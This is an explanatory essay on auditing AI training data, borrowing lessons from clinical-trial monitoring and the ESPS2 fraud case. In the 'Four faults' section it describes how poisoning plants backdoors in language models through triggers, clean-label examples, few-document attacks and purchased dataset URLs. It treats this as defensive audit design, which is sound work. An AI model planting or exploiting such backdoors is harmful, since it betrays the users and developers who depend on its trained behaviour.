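# Risk-based auditing of AI training data: lessons from clinical-trial monitoring for poisoning, benchmark contamination and provenance

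## What can go wrong in training data, and what an audit can show

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of documents that its developer gathers mostly from the public web. Some of those documents may be garbled or malicious, or may contain questions that the developer will later use to test the model. Developers train on "massive datasets beyond what humans can scrutinize" (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*), so an auditor has to choose which documents to look at and what to look for.

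People who run clinical trials have faced a version of this choice for decades. A large trial collects its data at many hospitals, any of which can make mistakes or invent results. Traditionally, trial organizers sent staff to every hospital to compare the trial's data with the patients' notes. *Application of Statistical Methods for Central Statistical Monitoring* describes this work as costly and of limited value for data quality. Statisticians have since found ways to identify suspect hospitals without visiting them.

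An auditor of training data could likewise check everything, sample at random, compare sources statistically, or inspect where warning signs point. Which of these methods finds consequential errors, meaning errors that change a trial's conclusion or a model's behaviour, at an acceptable cost? No published study appears to have applied the evidence from clinical trials to training corpora, so each lesson carried over from trials is an inference that needs its own test, and some may not hold.

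### From crawl to final mix

A curation pipeline, a series of mostly automatic steps, turns the raw web into a finished corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The pipeline started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that periodically copies much of the public web and gives the copies away. A program extracted the text from each page. Fixed rules then removed pages from blocklisted addresses, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English. After this filtering, 38.8 billion of the 252.6 billion documents remained.

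Exact duplicates made up 67% of the remaining documents. The team removed these, then near-duplicates, such as one article that several sites carry under different headers, and finally long passages that recurred across the collection. This left 9.7 billion web documents. The team sorted them by topic and quality score, and added academic PDFs, program code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. The resulting pool contained 9.31 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) in 9.97 billion documents.

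The model trained on a final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, not on the whole pool. About three-quarters of the mix was web text. Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions by training many small models on different mixes, and they repeated the highest-scoring web text up to seven times while dropping the lowest. An auditor has to account for this repetition and removal, because a document drawn at random from the pool is more likely than not one that the model never trained on, while a faulty document that scored well may appear several times in the mix.

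Other developers order the steps differently. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies early, cutting 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and screens web addresses afterwards, leaving 39.1 billion. Still, *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of existing web pipelines as "largely homogeneous". If that is right, a fault that one developer's filters miss will probably get past several other developers' filters too.

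All this concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Shorter stages follow. Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage on long documents, and then fine-tuning, which used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions to teach the model how to respond. Ai2 has kept the same order for its base models. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, reports up to 5.07 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for each of the next two stages.

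Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, so one bad example has more influence. They often come from paid annotators or other models instead of a web crawl. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual examples in its fine-tuning data, which would be difficult among billions of web pages.

### Four faults

*Poisoning* is the deliberate placing of data in a corpus to change what the trained model does. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form, in which an attacker adds a chosen signal, the trigger, to some training examples and changes the paired responses. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives the attacker's chosen response. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. In the earliest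 case in the review, an attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images, and the model learned to misread signs with those stickers.

The same review describes "model poisoning", in which an attacker who controls the training procedure uses it to plant a backdoor. Even a full inspection of the corpus may not reveal that backdoor. The review also describes "clean label" attacks, in which every altered example still looks correct to a human reviewer, so reading even all the documents is a weak defence.

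*Benchmark contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, word for word or reworded. For example, a student posts an exam problem with its solution on a forum, a web crawler copies the page into the training data, and the model later scores well on that exam because it has already seen the solution. Contamination can also distort research results. Ettinger and colleagues point to work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which contaminated midtraining data made meaningless rewards look as effective as true ones.

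*Corruption* covers accidental or careless faults, such as garbled text, wrong labels or the wrong language. PDFs are a regular source of it because software has to reconstruct the text from the page layout. Ettinger and colleagues dropped any PDF in which their main extraction tool failed on more than one page in 250. Extractions that finish but produce nonsense are harder to catch.

*Provenance failure* means that the record of where data came from, who changed it and the terms of its use is missing or wrong. Some dataset publishers release a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an outsider can buy one of these addresses and, without any visible change to the list, replace the content that everyone who later downloads the dataset receives from it.

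The four differ in whether anyone intends the fault, and in how many faulty items it takes to do harm.

| Fault | Deliberate? | Can a few items do the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Yes | Yes, for a backdoor |
| Benchmark contamination | Usually not | Yes, for the score on that one test |
| Corruption | No, though it includes carelessness | Rarely in pretraining, more easily in a small fine-tuning set |
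| Provenance failure | Usually not, though outsiders can exploit it | Sometimes: one purchased address, or one work used without permission |

Faults that do harm only when they affect many items are easy to find in a modest sample. Accidental faults also don't adapt, so a check that finds garbled PDFs this year should find them next year, whereas an attacker can study the check and write documents that evade it. Poisoning is hard to catch for both reasons: it can take few documents, and the attacker can adapt. The number of documents a backdoor requires seems to stay near 250 however large the corpus grows, so a modest sample is even less likely to include them in a larger corpus. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *OPEN-1B* to methods that verify a training run only probabilistically, because a backdoor may need so few data points that the check misses them.

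### The vocabulary of trials

The current international standard for running trials, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), supplies most of the terms. A *sponsor*, usually a company or a university, takes responsibility for the trial. Patients take part at *centres*, the hospitals and clinics that the guideline calls investigator sites. For each patient, the centre records the values that the trial's plan requires on a *case report form* and reports them to the sponsor. Those values come from the *source records*, which are the hospital notes and laboratory results.

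*Source data verification* compares the form with the source records. The *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of Proportional Assist Ventilation*, which concerns patients on breathing machines, includes this check for critical items and for a selection of participants. Under the older practice of 100% verification, monitors checked every patient's records.

*Central statistical monitoring* does not require visits to the trial centres. Statisticians compare each centre's data with the data from all the others and look for patterns that ordinary variation does not explain. In *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (2024), de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, most of whom work for a supplier of software for this kind of monitoring, give the example of a centre whose patients have a mean temperature of 35.5 °C, against 36.9 °C across the trial. The thermometer may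 be faulty, or someone may have made up the readings. Statisticians cannot tell which from the data alone, so the study team has to investigate.

For training data, a source such as a website or an annotator would correspond to the centre, a document in the corpus to the form, and the original page or file to the hospital notes. The analogy is loose, because hospital notes are better evidence about the patient than the form is, but a web page is no better evidence about the world than the text extracted from it. Comparing the text with the page therefore reveals extraction errors but not poisoning that was already on the page. Statistical comparison also assumes, as de Viron and colleagues state, that data from different centres in one trial should be largely similar, and there is no reason to expect that of a recipe site and a law journal.

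Curating training data is also not the same as monitoring it. In *Making a distinction between data cleaning and central monitoring in clinical trials*, Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2021) complain that trial staff have confused cleaning with monitoring. Cleaning checks that entries fall within plausible ranges and that events occur in a logical order. Most curation filters are a form of cleaning because they check one document at a time against a fixed rule, so a source that produces neat, plausible, fabricated text will pass them.

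### Four kinds of check

Human readers cannot check everything in a large training corpus. The web portion of the corpus in *K2-V2* (2025) has about 6.4 billion documents and more than 3.5 trillion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need roughly 117,000 years to read it. Software can check all of it, but only for faults that someone can describe in advance. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a search of all 806 data files, about 805 billion tokens, for runs of 13 consecutive units of text shared with the developer's test questions. Such a search can miss a reworded question. The split between what a machine can check exhaustively and what needs a person's judgement was never as sharp in clinical trials.

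An auditor can use random sampling without already suspecting a problem. The auditor reads a few hundred randomly chosen documents and estimates how common each fault is, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. The European Medicines Agency accepts sampling for comparing trial data with source records, and advises adjusting the sample size based on earlier findings.

**Statistical comparison of sources** uses all the data, but it judges whole sources rather than single items. Running it mostly takes computing time. It works only if the auditor knows which source each document came from, so a provenance failure can make it unusable.

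**Warning indicators** are preset measures that prompt an inspection. In a trial, one might be low compliance with a required procedure; for a website, it might be a recent change of owner. Choosing what to measure requires a judgement about risk, and the European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to consider how likely a harm is, how easily it could be detected, and how much damage it would do. An indicator covers only the risks that its designer thought of. Statistical comparison can find problems the designer did not anticipate, and the two methods work well together. The agency's guideline allows sponsors to use central analysis to help choose which centres to visit.

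Each of these checks requires access to the data. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish closed models, which outsiders can only query, from open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public while much about the data may stay private, and open-source models, whose developers also publish the data and recipe. Outsiders can run all four checks only on open-source models. For the other two groups, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) covers a different kind of "training data auditing", which infers from a model whether particular texts were in its training data. This can help to settle a copyright dispute, but it does not show whether the texts were sound.

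### Measuring a check

A check's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty items it finds, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% checked a corpus of 10,000 documents, 100 of them faulty, the reviewer would flag 80 faulty documents and 495 sound ones. About six in seven flags would be false alarms, despite the low false-positive rate.

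Suppose the reviewer reads only 300 documents, drawn at random. About three will be faulty, and the chance of recognising at least one is about 91%. This chance is the audit's *power*, the probability that it detects a fault of a given size when the fault is there. With a sample of 100, the power would be about 55%. With a sample of 300 but only 10 faulty documents in the corpus instead of 100, it would be about 22%, even though the reviewer is just as good at recognising faults. A statement that an audit "found nothing" therefore means little unless the reader knows how small a fault it could have found.

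False alarms cost money too, since someone must investigate each one. The overall score that de Viron and colleagues use to rank centres may flag more than 5% of them even when none is truly unusual, which they consider desirable as a precaution. That is defensible in a trial with a few dozen centres. If an audit flagged individual documents instead, a 5% false-positive rate across Dolma 3's final mix would produce more than 190 million false alarms.

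Sensitivity is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing how many bad items a check missed. In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers had datasets in which the fraudulent cases were labelled, so they could calculate sensitivity. Others had only unlabelled data, so they could count and examine the points their methods flagged but couldn't count the ones the methods missed.

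## Checking every record in clinical trials

Full source data verification, the comparison of every value in a trial with the hospital notes, is expensive. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that site visits devoted mainly to verification account for up to 25% of a trial's total cost. ACRO (2025), an association of companies that run trials under contract, reports that an "unexpected number" of trials still rely on 100% verification.

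Because so many trials have paid for complete checks, researchers can look back and see what the checks changed.

### How many values verification corrects

Sheetz and colleagues used logs of more than 7,000 trials from Medidata, a company that sells software for collecting trial data. They kept completed trials in which monitors had verified at least 30% of the data and in which automatic checks, data managers and monitors had all raised queries (questions to a centre about a doubtful value). That left 1,168 trials from 53 sponsors.

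Staff at the centres corrected 3.7% of the values they entered. Automatic checks prompted corrections to 1.4% of all values, verification to 1.1%, and reviews by data managers, doctors and statisticians to 1.2%. The verification figure is a median across trials. It ranged by field from 0.5% in studies of how the body processes a drug to 2.7% in cancer trials.

The software logs when a monitor verifies a value and when someone changes it, but not the reason for the change. Monitors also often leave handwritten questions instead of raising a query in the system. Sheetz and colleagues therefore used timing to decide which corrections to credit to verification. They counted a correction if a centre made it while a monitor's query was open. They also counted it if it came within a set period after a monitor had checked that patient's visit and no other query could explain it. This method can overcount,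 as when a nurse happens to fix a typing mistake the day after a monitor's visit, or undercount, as when a centre takes a month to act on a handwritten note.

The team also could not use the logs to separate critical data from the rest, so a corrected date of death counts the same as a trivial correction. The logs also did not distinguish verification from "source data review", in which a monitor reads the notes to see whether the centre followed the trial's plan. This distinction may matter, because when eight drug companies gave the team 1,376 major or critical findings from their internal audits, they linked 39% to source data review but only 11% to verification.

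Three of the ten authors worked for Medidata and the other seven for drug companies. They declared no conflict of interest, but less verification saves drug companies money, and Medidata sells the kind of software that would partly replace it. Fierce Biotech's *Medidata and TransCelerate beat the drum for risk-based monitoring* reports that Medidata had signed a deal earlier that year with TransCelerate, the non-profit consortium of drug companies behind the study. The counts come from software logs, so these interests give little reason to doubt them. There is more reason to be cautious about the conclusion that verification has a "negligible impact" on data quality, because a correction rate of 1.1% could still matter a great deal if the corrections were to data on the main outcome.

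One of the study's results favours site visits. In the median trial, centres first recorded 7.5% of adverse events (harms that patients suffer during a trial, whatever the cause) within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Some of these late entries had other causes, such as slow laboratory results, but a monitor reading the notes can notice omissions that an automatic check would miss. Software can flag an empty field for a scheduled blood test, but it cannot detect an unreported migraine, because there is no expected number of migraines to check against.

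### Where the 2.4% figure comes from

Advocates of lighter monitoring often quote another number, 2.4%, which is easy to mistake for an error rate. It comes from a May 2013 position paper that TransCelerate's *Member Research* page lists as the foundation of the consortium's monitoring method. The paper used a small sample of nine trials from six sponsors, according to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a table that accompanies a later review of verification.

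Later accounts differ on what the 2.4% is a share of. Sheetz and colleagues describe it as the share of queries *in critical data* that came from verification, as does Medidata's *The Role of Source Data Verification (SDV) and Source Data Review (SDR)*. But an earlier Medidata article, *Achieving Optimal Patient Data Quality* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2013), written five months after the position paper, gives it as the share of *all* queries that both came from verification and concerned critical data. If a trial raised 1,000 queries, 300 of them about critical data, verification would account for about 7 of those 300 on the first reading and 24 on the second.

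The second reading seems more likely. Zink (2015), in *Risk-Based Approaches to Assess Data Integrity in Medical Product Development*, cites the position paper for two figures, 7.8% for all data and 2.4% for critical data, and gives both as shares of "overall queries". If so, a little under a third of the queries from verification concerned critical data.

Neither version gives the share of data that was wrong or the share of errors that monitors caught. A query does not necessarily indicate an error, and counting queries misses everything that monitors handle on paper. Sheetz and colleagues counted corrections instead and attributed a median of 32% of them to verification. TransCelerate presents their study as an expansion of the 2013 analysis, and the study's figures are better to quote.

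### The same patients, with and without verification

To find out whether corrections mattered, statisticians have to analyse the same trial with and without them, rather than just count them. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, had an unusual opportunity to do this. Their trial compared an experimental treatment with a control in 533 patients with advanced cancer at 75 British centres. Late in the trial, its managers decided to verify all the important data for every patient. A small team of monitors went through the hospital notes in 2006 and 2007 and entered the verified data in a new database, leaving the original intact. The statisticians ignored everything after a common cut-off date so that longer follow-up in the new database would not look like a correction.

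The trial's main outcome was survival. The statisticians summarised it as a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups. Here a value above 1 favoured the experimental treatment. The hazard ratio was 1.18 in both the original and the verified data, although the monitors had found another 29 deaths and the two databases disagreed on 13 dates of death. Some of these disagreements look like typing errors, since two pairs of dates differ only in the year and one only in the month.

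The time until a patient's cancer progressed or the patient died is a harder test, because it differed between the databases for 132 patients, about a quarter of them, sometimes by more than a year. The hazard ratio changed from 1.29 to 1.30.

Tumour response, a secondary outcome, changed much more. Doctors judged from scans whether each patient's tumours had shrunk by at least 30% or disappeared. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a response on the experimental treatment by the odds on the control, fell from 2.45 to 1.67. Verification added a net seven responders to the control group and removed a net five from the experimental group, which cut the gap in response rates from 11.2 to 6.7 percentage points.

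Part of the change came from judgement, since 62 of the 460 scans classified in both databases were classified differently. Missing scans probably mattered too. The monitors found 125 scans that were not in the original database. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe these as similarly distributed between the groups, but by their counts, the number of patients with no scan on record fell by 23 in the control group and by only 5 in the experimental group. The odds ratios count patients without a scan as non-responders, so the missing scans may have made the control treatment look worse than it was.

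The verified data could also be wrong. The monitors missed 35 scans that the original database contained. They also failed to notice that four patients were ineligible, three because a scan fell outside the permitted 30 days and one because of a different type of cancer. The trial team had already identified all four. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that the monitors lacked the clinical knowledge to recognise the problem. For tumour response, they recommend a system that tracks expected scans and a committee that judges the scans without knowing which treatment each patient received.

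For survival, they also obtained dates of death from the national register, and the hazard ratio was again 1.18. They estimate that this cost about £2,000, compared with £21,400 to verify the survival data at the centres.

This was a single academic trial that paid centres nothing per patient, which removed an obvious motive for inventing data. Statisticians had also cleaned the key variables before the monitors started, so the comparison measures what verification adds to a trial that already has other checks.

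### ICON6

A second trial went through the same exercise at much greater expense. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial for use* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened after a university-run trial found that the drug cediranib delayed the return of ovarian cancer. The trial had involved few site visits. AstraZeneca, the drug's maker, wanted to apply for a licence, and the trial team expected regulators to require full verification.

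Contractors spent 594 visit days at 63 centres and raised 3,253 queries, nearly seven per patient. The team estimates that the work was its main task for two years and took the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff on the team and nine full-time contractors.

The checks changed the recorded time of progression or death for 34 patients, but the hazard ratio for the main comparison stayed at 0.57. In ICON6, a value *below* 1 favoured the new drug. The table gives the results of both trials, with 95% confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) in brackets.

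| Trial and outcome | Before verification | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Tudur Smith and colleagues: death, hazard ratio | 1.18 (0.99–1.42) | 1.18 (0.99–1.41) |
| Tudur Smith and colleagues: progression or death, hazard ratio | 1.29 (1.08–1.54) | 1.30 (1.09–1.54) |
| Tudur Smith and colleagues: tumour response, odds ratio | 2.45 (1.49–4.04) | 1.67 (1.04–2.68) |
| ICON6: progression or death, hazard ratio | 0.57 (0.45–0.74) | 0.57 (0.44–0.73) |

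The ICON6 paper also gives error rates of 0.47% for key data and 0.18% for supporting data, but these come from checking whether staff had copied the paper forms correctly into the database, not from source data verification. The contractor never gave the team a summary of the changes that came from comparing the forms with the notes, so there is no error rate for verification. The "after" figure in the table reflects both checks.

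As in the earlier trial, re-reading the scans had more effect than checking the records. Radiologists who did not know which treatment each patient had received added a progression for 3 patients and removed one for 21, and the hazard ratio became 0.64. The drug still appeared to work, though slightly less well.

Verification did expose one systematic error. In both phases of treatment, it raised the recorded severity grade of high blood pressure for 12% of patients and lowered it for none. The official grading scale had changed early in the trial to use fixed numerical limits, but many doctors had kept using the old version. The error affected the treatment groups about equally, so it did not distort the comparison between them, but the original data understated how common high blood pressure was.

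Sponsors and funders still ask for this kind of checking. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (2025) reports that a US federal funder requested extensive retrospective verification of I-SPY COVID, a trial run without site visits during the pandemic.

### Why random errors rarely change the answer

Most of the errors in the cancer trial looked like slips that fell on both treatment groups alike, and a short calculation shows why such slips do so little harm. Take an outcome with a yes/no answer, such as whether a patient recovers. Suppose staff record the wrong answer with probability *e*, in both groups and in both directions. If the true recovery rate in a group is *p*, the recorded rate is

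*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

On the left, the first term covers patients who recovered and whose forms say so. The second covers patients who did not recover but whose forms say they did. Subtracting one group's recorded rate from the other's cancels the *e* that stands alone, which leaves

recorded difference = (1 − 2*e*) × true difference.

With an error rate of 1%, a true difference of 10 percentage points becomes 9.8. At 10% it becomes 8, and at 50% it disappears because the recorded outcomes are then random. On average, random errors of this kind make a real effect look smaller, and they do not create an effect where there is none.

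Random errors somewhat reduce a trial's power, which a sponsor can restore by enrolling more patients. If the true recovery rates are 20% and 30%, an error rate of 1% means the trial needs about 6% more patients. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest enlarging trials to guard against such errors, where it is ethical.

The calculation depends on equal error rates in the two groups. Suppose 20% of patients recover on either treatment, but staff who know which patients received the new drug record 5% of its failures as recoveries. The recorded recovery rate for the new drug is then 24%, so it looks better than the other treatment when it is not. Even equal error rates can mislead in a trial meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, because the errors make the two look more alike.

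Random errors do more damage when the outcome is rare. Suppose a side effect affects 1 patient in 1,000 on one treatment and 2 in 1,000 on the other, and staff again make errors at a rate of 1%. The recorded rates are about 1.1% and 1.2%. The difference still shrinks by only 2%, but most of the recorded cases are now false, and the trial would need about eight times as many patients to detect the difference as it would without errors.

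Scattered corruption, such as an occasional garbled page among billions, is the closest match in training data to a random slip in a trial record. By analogy, finding and fixing every such page should change a model very little. This is an inference, because a model does not simply average its documents. Training models on data with known amounts of random damage would test it. The reasoning does not apply to poisoning. An attacker writes every poisoned document to push the model in the same direction and picks a trigger that ordinary documents seldom contain, so the sound documents do little to dilute the effect. Contamination is also one-sided, because leaked answers tend to raise a test score.

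### The errors that monitors miss

A monitor's corrections reveal only the errors that the monitor noticed. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024), a scoping review (a survey of the available evidence), looked for absolute measures of verification's accuracy and found none. It argues that sponsors who cut verification without knowing what share of errors it catches cannot know the risk of missing something critical, and that this goes against good clinical practice. The review also describes verification itself as a "fallible manual process" that could never guarantee good data.

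Even a repeat check would not establish the sensitivity, or the share of errors that monitors catch, because the hospital notes may be wrong and a second monitor may miss the same errors as the first. Zink repeats a claim that human review is "only 85% accurate", but overall accuracy is a poor substitute for sensitivity. If 1% of values are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches no errors.

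The cancer trial allows a rough estimate of the monitors' sensitivity for two kinds of item. They recorded 460 of the 495 scans in the original database (93%) but recognised none of the four ineligible patients. Four patients are too few to support a percentage, and finding a scan is not quite the same as finding an error. Still, the difference suggests that a single sensitivity figure for all verification would not mean much.

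For a sponsor deciding whether to drop full verification, the objection does less than one might expect to weaken the case against checking everything. The trial would lose the effect of the corrections that monitors actually make, which the before-and-after comparisons measure directly. In the cancer trial, the corrections did not change the survival result, whether the monitors had caught 90% of the errors or 40%. If monitors do miss many errors, full verification has also been giving sponsors less protection than they thought.

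The objection is stronger against anyone who treats verified data as clean, or who assumes that the missed errors resemble the ones monitors found. Comparing a form with the notes is a good way to find copying mistakes, which are mostly random, but it often misses faults that take clinical knowledge to recognise. It can miss fraud altogether if someone has invented both the notes and the form. In one large stroke trial, site visits failed to expose a centre that had fabricated patients. The known errors may look harmless partly because verification is best at finding harmless ones.

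A stronger test is to vary the amount of checking and then inspect all the data in the same way. The ADAMON study similarly assigned centres at random to lighter or heavier monitoring. The review's appendix also lists Andersen and colleagues (2014), who checked more than 3.2 million values from three trials after the trials had finished. They compared data that monitors had verified during the trials with unverified data, and concluded that complete verification gave only a "marginal" reduction in the error rate.

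Some studies in the appendix disagree. Giganti and colleagues (2019) verified the records of 250 patients in an HIV registry in the Caribbean and Latin America, and concluded that the better data might change researchers' findings. Maruszewski and colleagues (2005) found seven deaths missing from the unverified data of a European heart surgery registry, but saw no statistical difference between verified and unverified data overall. The HIV registry had few checks on its data before verification, whereas the trials that Sheetz and colleagues studied had automatic checks and data managers, who caught many errors without comparing the data with the notes.

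In this respect a web corpus may be closer to a registry than to a trial. Nobody designed the pages as forms or trained their authors to fill them in, and curation filters do only some of the work that data managers do in a trial. An auditor should therefore measure error rates in a sample of the corpus rather than borrow the 1.1% correction rate from trials.

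## Finding a fabricating centre by statistics

Site visits failed to expose a fabricating centre in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2), a trial that ran from 1989 to 1995. It is one of the few trials with a detailed public record of fraud. ESPS2 tested aspirin, dipyridamole and a combination of the two against placebo in patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. Sixty centres in 13 countries enrolled 7,040 patients. The fabricating centre, known as centre 2013, enrolled 438, almost four times the average for the others.

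*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reports that serious inconsistencies on the centre's forms made the trial's steering committee doubt its data. *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012) quotes the trial team's account. The team suspected fraud early in recruitment, but intensive monitoring did not settle the question, and an external audit "also failed to establish guilt or innocence".

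In June 1993, a year after the team began a detailed statistical assessment of the centre, blood samples confirmed the fabrication. The concentrations of the trial drugs did not match the prescribed doses. Later tests of blood proteins indicated that every sample from the centre was a mixture of blood from a few people. Most of the patients were real and had the disease, but they had never received the trial drugs. A court eventually convicted the doctor responsible.

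The team left all 438 patients out of the final analysis, and the trial's results hardly changed. Patients who never take a drug cannot benefit from it, whichever group they are in, so including them makes the groups look more alike. They made up about 6% of the trial, so keeping them would have shrunk a true difference of 10 percentage points to about 9.4. In the most thoroughly documented success of statistical monitoring, then, the fraud had little effect on the results. This may be common, as Buyse, George and colleagues (1999) argue in *The role of biostatistics in the prevention* that many frauds have little effect on a trial's conclusions. A sponsor still has good reason to look for fraud, because nobody knows in advance whether it favours one treatment.

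### How the reanalysis worked

In 2020 a team drawn mostly from CluePoints, a company that sells central monitoring software, obtained the ESPS2 database to test whether the software would identify centre 2013. The analysts did not know which centre had committed the fraud, or the type or extent of the fraud. Marc Buyse, a co-author, had also co-written the 2012 paper that described the case. But de Viron and Trotta ran the analysis, and the software applies the same tests to every centre, so a hint would have helped little.

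The software ran 838 tests on each of the 60 centres. Of these, 337 checked for missing data and the number of records submitted, 319 compared categorical answers, and 167 compared measurements such as laboratory results. Two checked for weekend visits, which the trial did not allow. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability that an honest centre would differ from the rest by at least this much by chance alone.

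Honest centres differ for many reasons, such as the age of the local population, and a test that ignores this will flag too many of them. The software therefore uses *mixed-effects models*, which estimate how much centres normally vary and allow for it. Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*, set out the version for averages, which divides a centre's distance from the overall average by

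√(variance between centres + variance between patients ÷ number of patients at the centre).

Suppose that blood pressure averages 140 across a trial, with a standard deviation of 20 between patients and 4 between centres. One centre with 100 patients averages 146. In a simple test that allows only for variation between patients, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 2, so the centre is three standard deviations from the mean and the p-value is about 0.003. The mixed-effects model adds the variance between centres, 16, to the variance of the centre's average, 4. The standard deviation becomes √(16 + 4), or about 4.5, and the p-value rises to 0.18. Adding patients reduces only the variance of the centre's average, so the model does not flag a big centre merely for being slightly different.

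With 838 p-values per centre, about 42 would fall below 0.05 by chance, if all the centres were honest and the tests well calibrated. The software therefore combines them into a single "Data Inconsistency Score". It first takes their geometric mean, giving less weight to tests that largely repeat one another. Fronc and colleagues write a simplified version as

exp(Σ *w* log *p* ÷ Σ *w*),

where *p* is the p-value of each test and *w* its weight. A geometric mean responds strongly to very small values. For example, the p-values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 have an ordinary mean of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.06.

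For an honest centre with many independent tests, the geometric mean would be close to 0.37, so it cannot be read as a p-value. The software works out how unusual each centre's mean is by resampling, which recomputes a statistic on many random redraws of the data. This gives an overall p-value for the centre. The score is the number of powers of ten by which that p-value falls below 1, so a score of 4 corresponds to 1 in 10,000. The software flags any centre that scores 1.3 or more, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 or less.

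### Five flagged centres

Centre 2013 scored 4.14, the second highest of the 60. The highest score, 5.0, belonged to a centre whose 113 patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere. They had more severe bleeding and more abnormal test results during the trial, and de Viron and colleagues concluded that the unusual patients explained all of the differences. An inspector working down the ranking would have started with a centre that had apparently done nothing wrong.

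The other three flagged centres scored between 1.46 and 1.55. At a threshold of 0.05, about three of 60 honest centres should be flagged by chance, so these scores alone are weak evidence. But at one of the three, half of the 143 patients dropped out, and at another, which had only 15 patients, some readings had apparently been copied from visit to visit. De Viron and colleagues write that all three would have deserved a closer look in a live trial. Nobody can now establish whether they were false alarms, so the reanalysis does not give a reliable false-positive rate.

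In a live trial, staff review every signal and either close it as harmless or open an investigation, according to a 2024 study of current practice by de Viron and colleagues.

The team also repeated the analysis on earlier and earlier versions of the database to find out when the software would first have flagged centre 2013. The software flagged it with 25% of the centre's eventual data, which the trial had by 7 May 1991. The centre's score was then 1.73, the fourth highest. With 20% of the data, the score was 1.15, below the threshold.

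May 1991 is 13 months before the trial team's own statistical assessment. The gain might have been smaller in practice, because the reanalysis used data that staff had already cleaned, which de Viron and colleagues acknowledge may have made the problems easier to see. A flag also doesn't prove fabrication, and the trial team took a year to get from its assessment to the blood results. If an investigation starting in May 1991 had taken as long, the trial would have excluded the centre in about May 1992, after the centre had entered roughly 300 of its 438 patients.

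### Why invented data stand out

People who make up data tend to vary them too little. Venet and colleagues give an example from an eye-disease trial that measured vital signs at every visit. One patient's blood pressure was 130/80 at six visits in a row and then 120/80 at three more, and the breathing rate was 16 a minute at all nine. Each reading is plausible, and a monitor who compared them with the notes might have found no discrepancies. The pattern stands out only in comparison with other centres, where readings went up and down.

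Centre 2013 had the same fault on a larger scale. Pulse, blood pressure and many laboratory results varied unusually little, both between patients and from one visit to the next. If the blood samples were mixtures from the same few people, that would explain the laboratory results.

Fabricators also leave out minor everyday events. The centre reported some serious adverse events but no non-serious ones. It reported no bleeding, although half of the trial's patients were supposed to be taking aspirin, which makes bleeding more likely. Its patients also seemed to take their pills with remarkable regularity.

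Relationships between variables are even harder to invent. Someone can easily write down a believable height and weight for each of 50 patients but forget that taller people tend to weigh more. Buyse and colleagues base the whole approach on the premise that plausible data are hard to invent, especially with many variables. Venet and colleagues add that people are poor at producing random numbers, so the final digits of invented readings may be too uneven, and that invented visits may fall on weekends.

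All of these clues depend on the fabricator working by hand and not knowing the tests. A doctor who copied the records of real patients outside the trial would preserve the natural variation and most of the relationships between variables. Venet and colleagues mention that this has happened.

The clues also depend on every centre filling in the same form at the same kind of visit, and websites have no common form. In training data, the closest match to a trial centre is probably a paid annotator who labels the same kind of item as many others. An annotator who gives nearly identical answers to varied questions should stand out as centre 2013 did. A developer could test this inference from the trial evidence by asking a few annotators to invent their answers.

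### Faults that many centres share

Comparing centres works only if most of them are sound. De Viron and colleagues, citing earlier simulations, warn that the method may miss a fault that affects more than about 20% of the data, such as a common misunderstanding of the trial's rules. The faulty data then shift the average and raise the software's estimate of how much centres normally vary.

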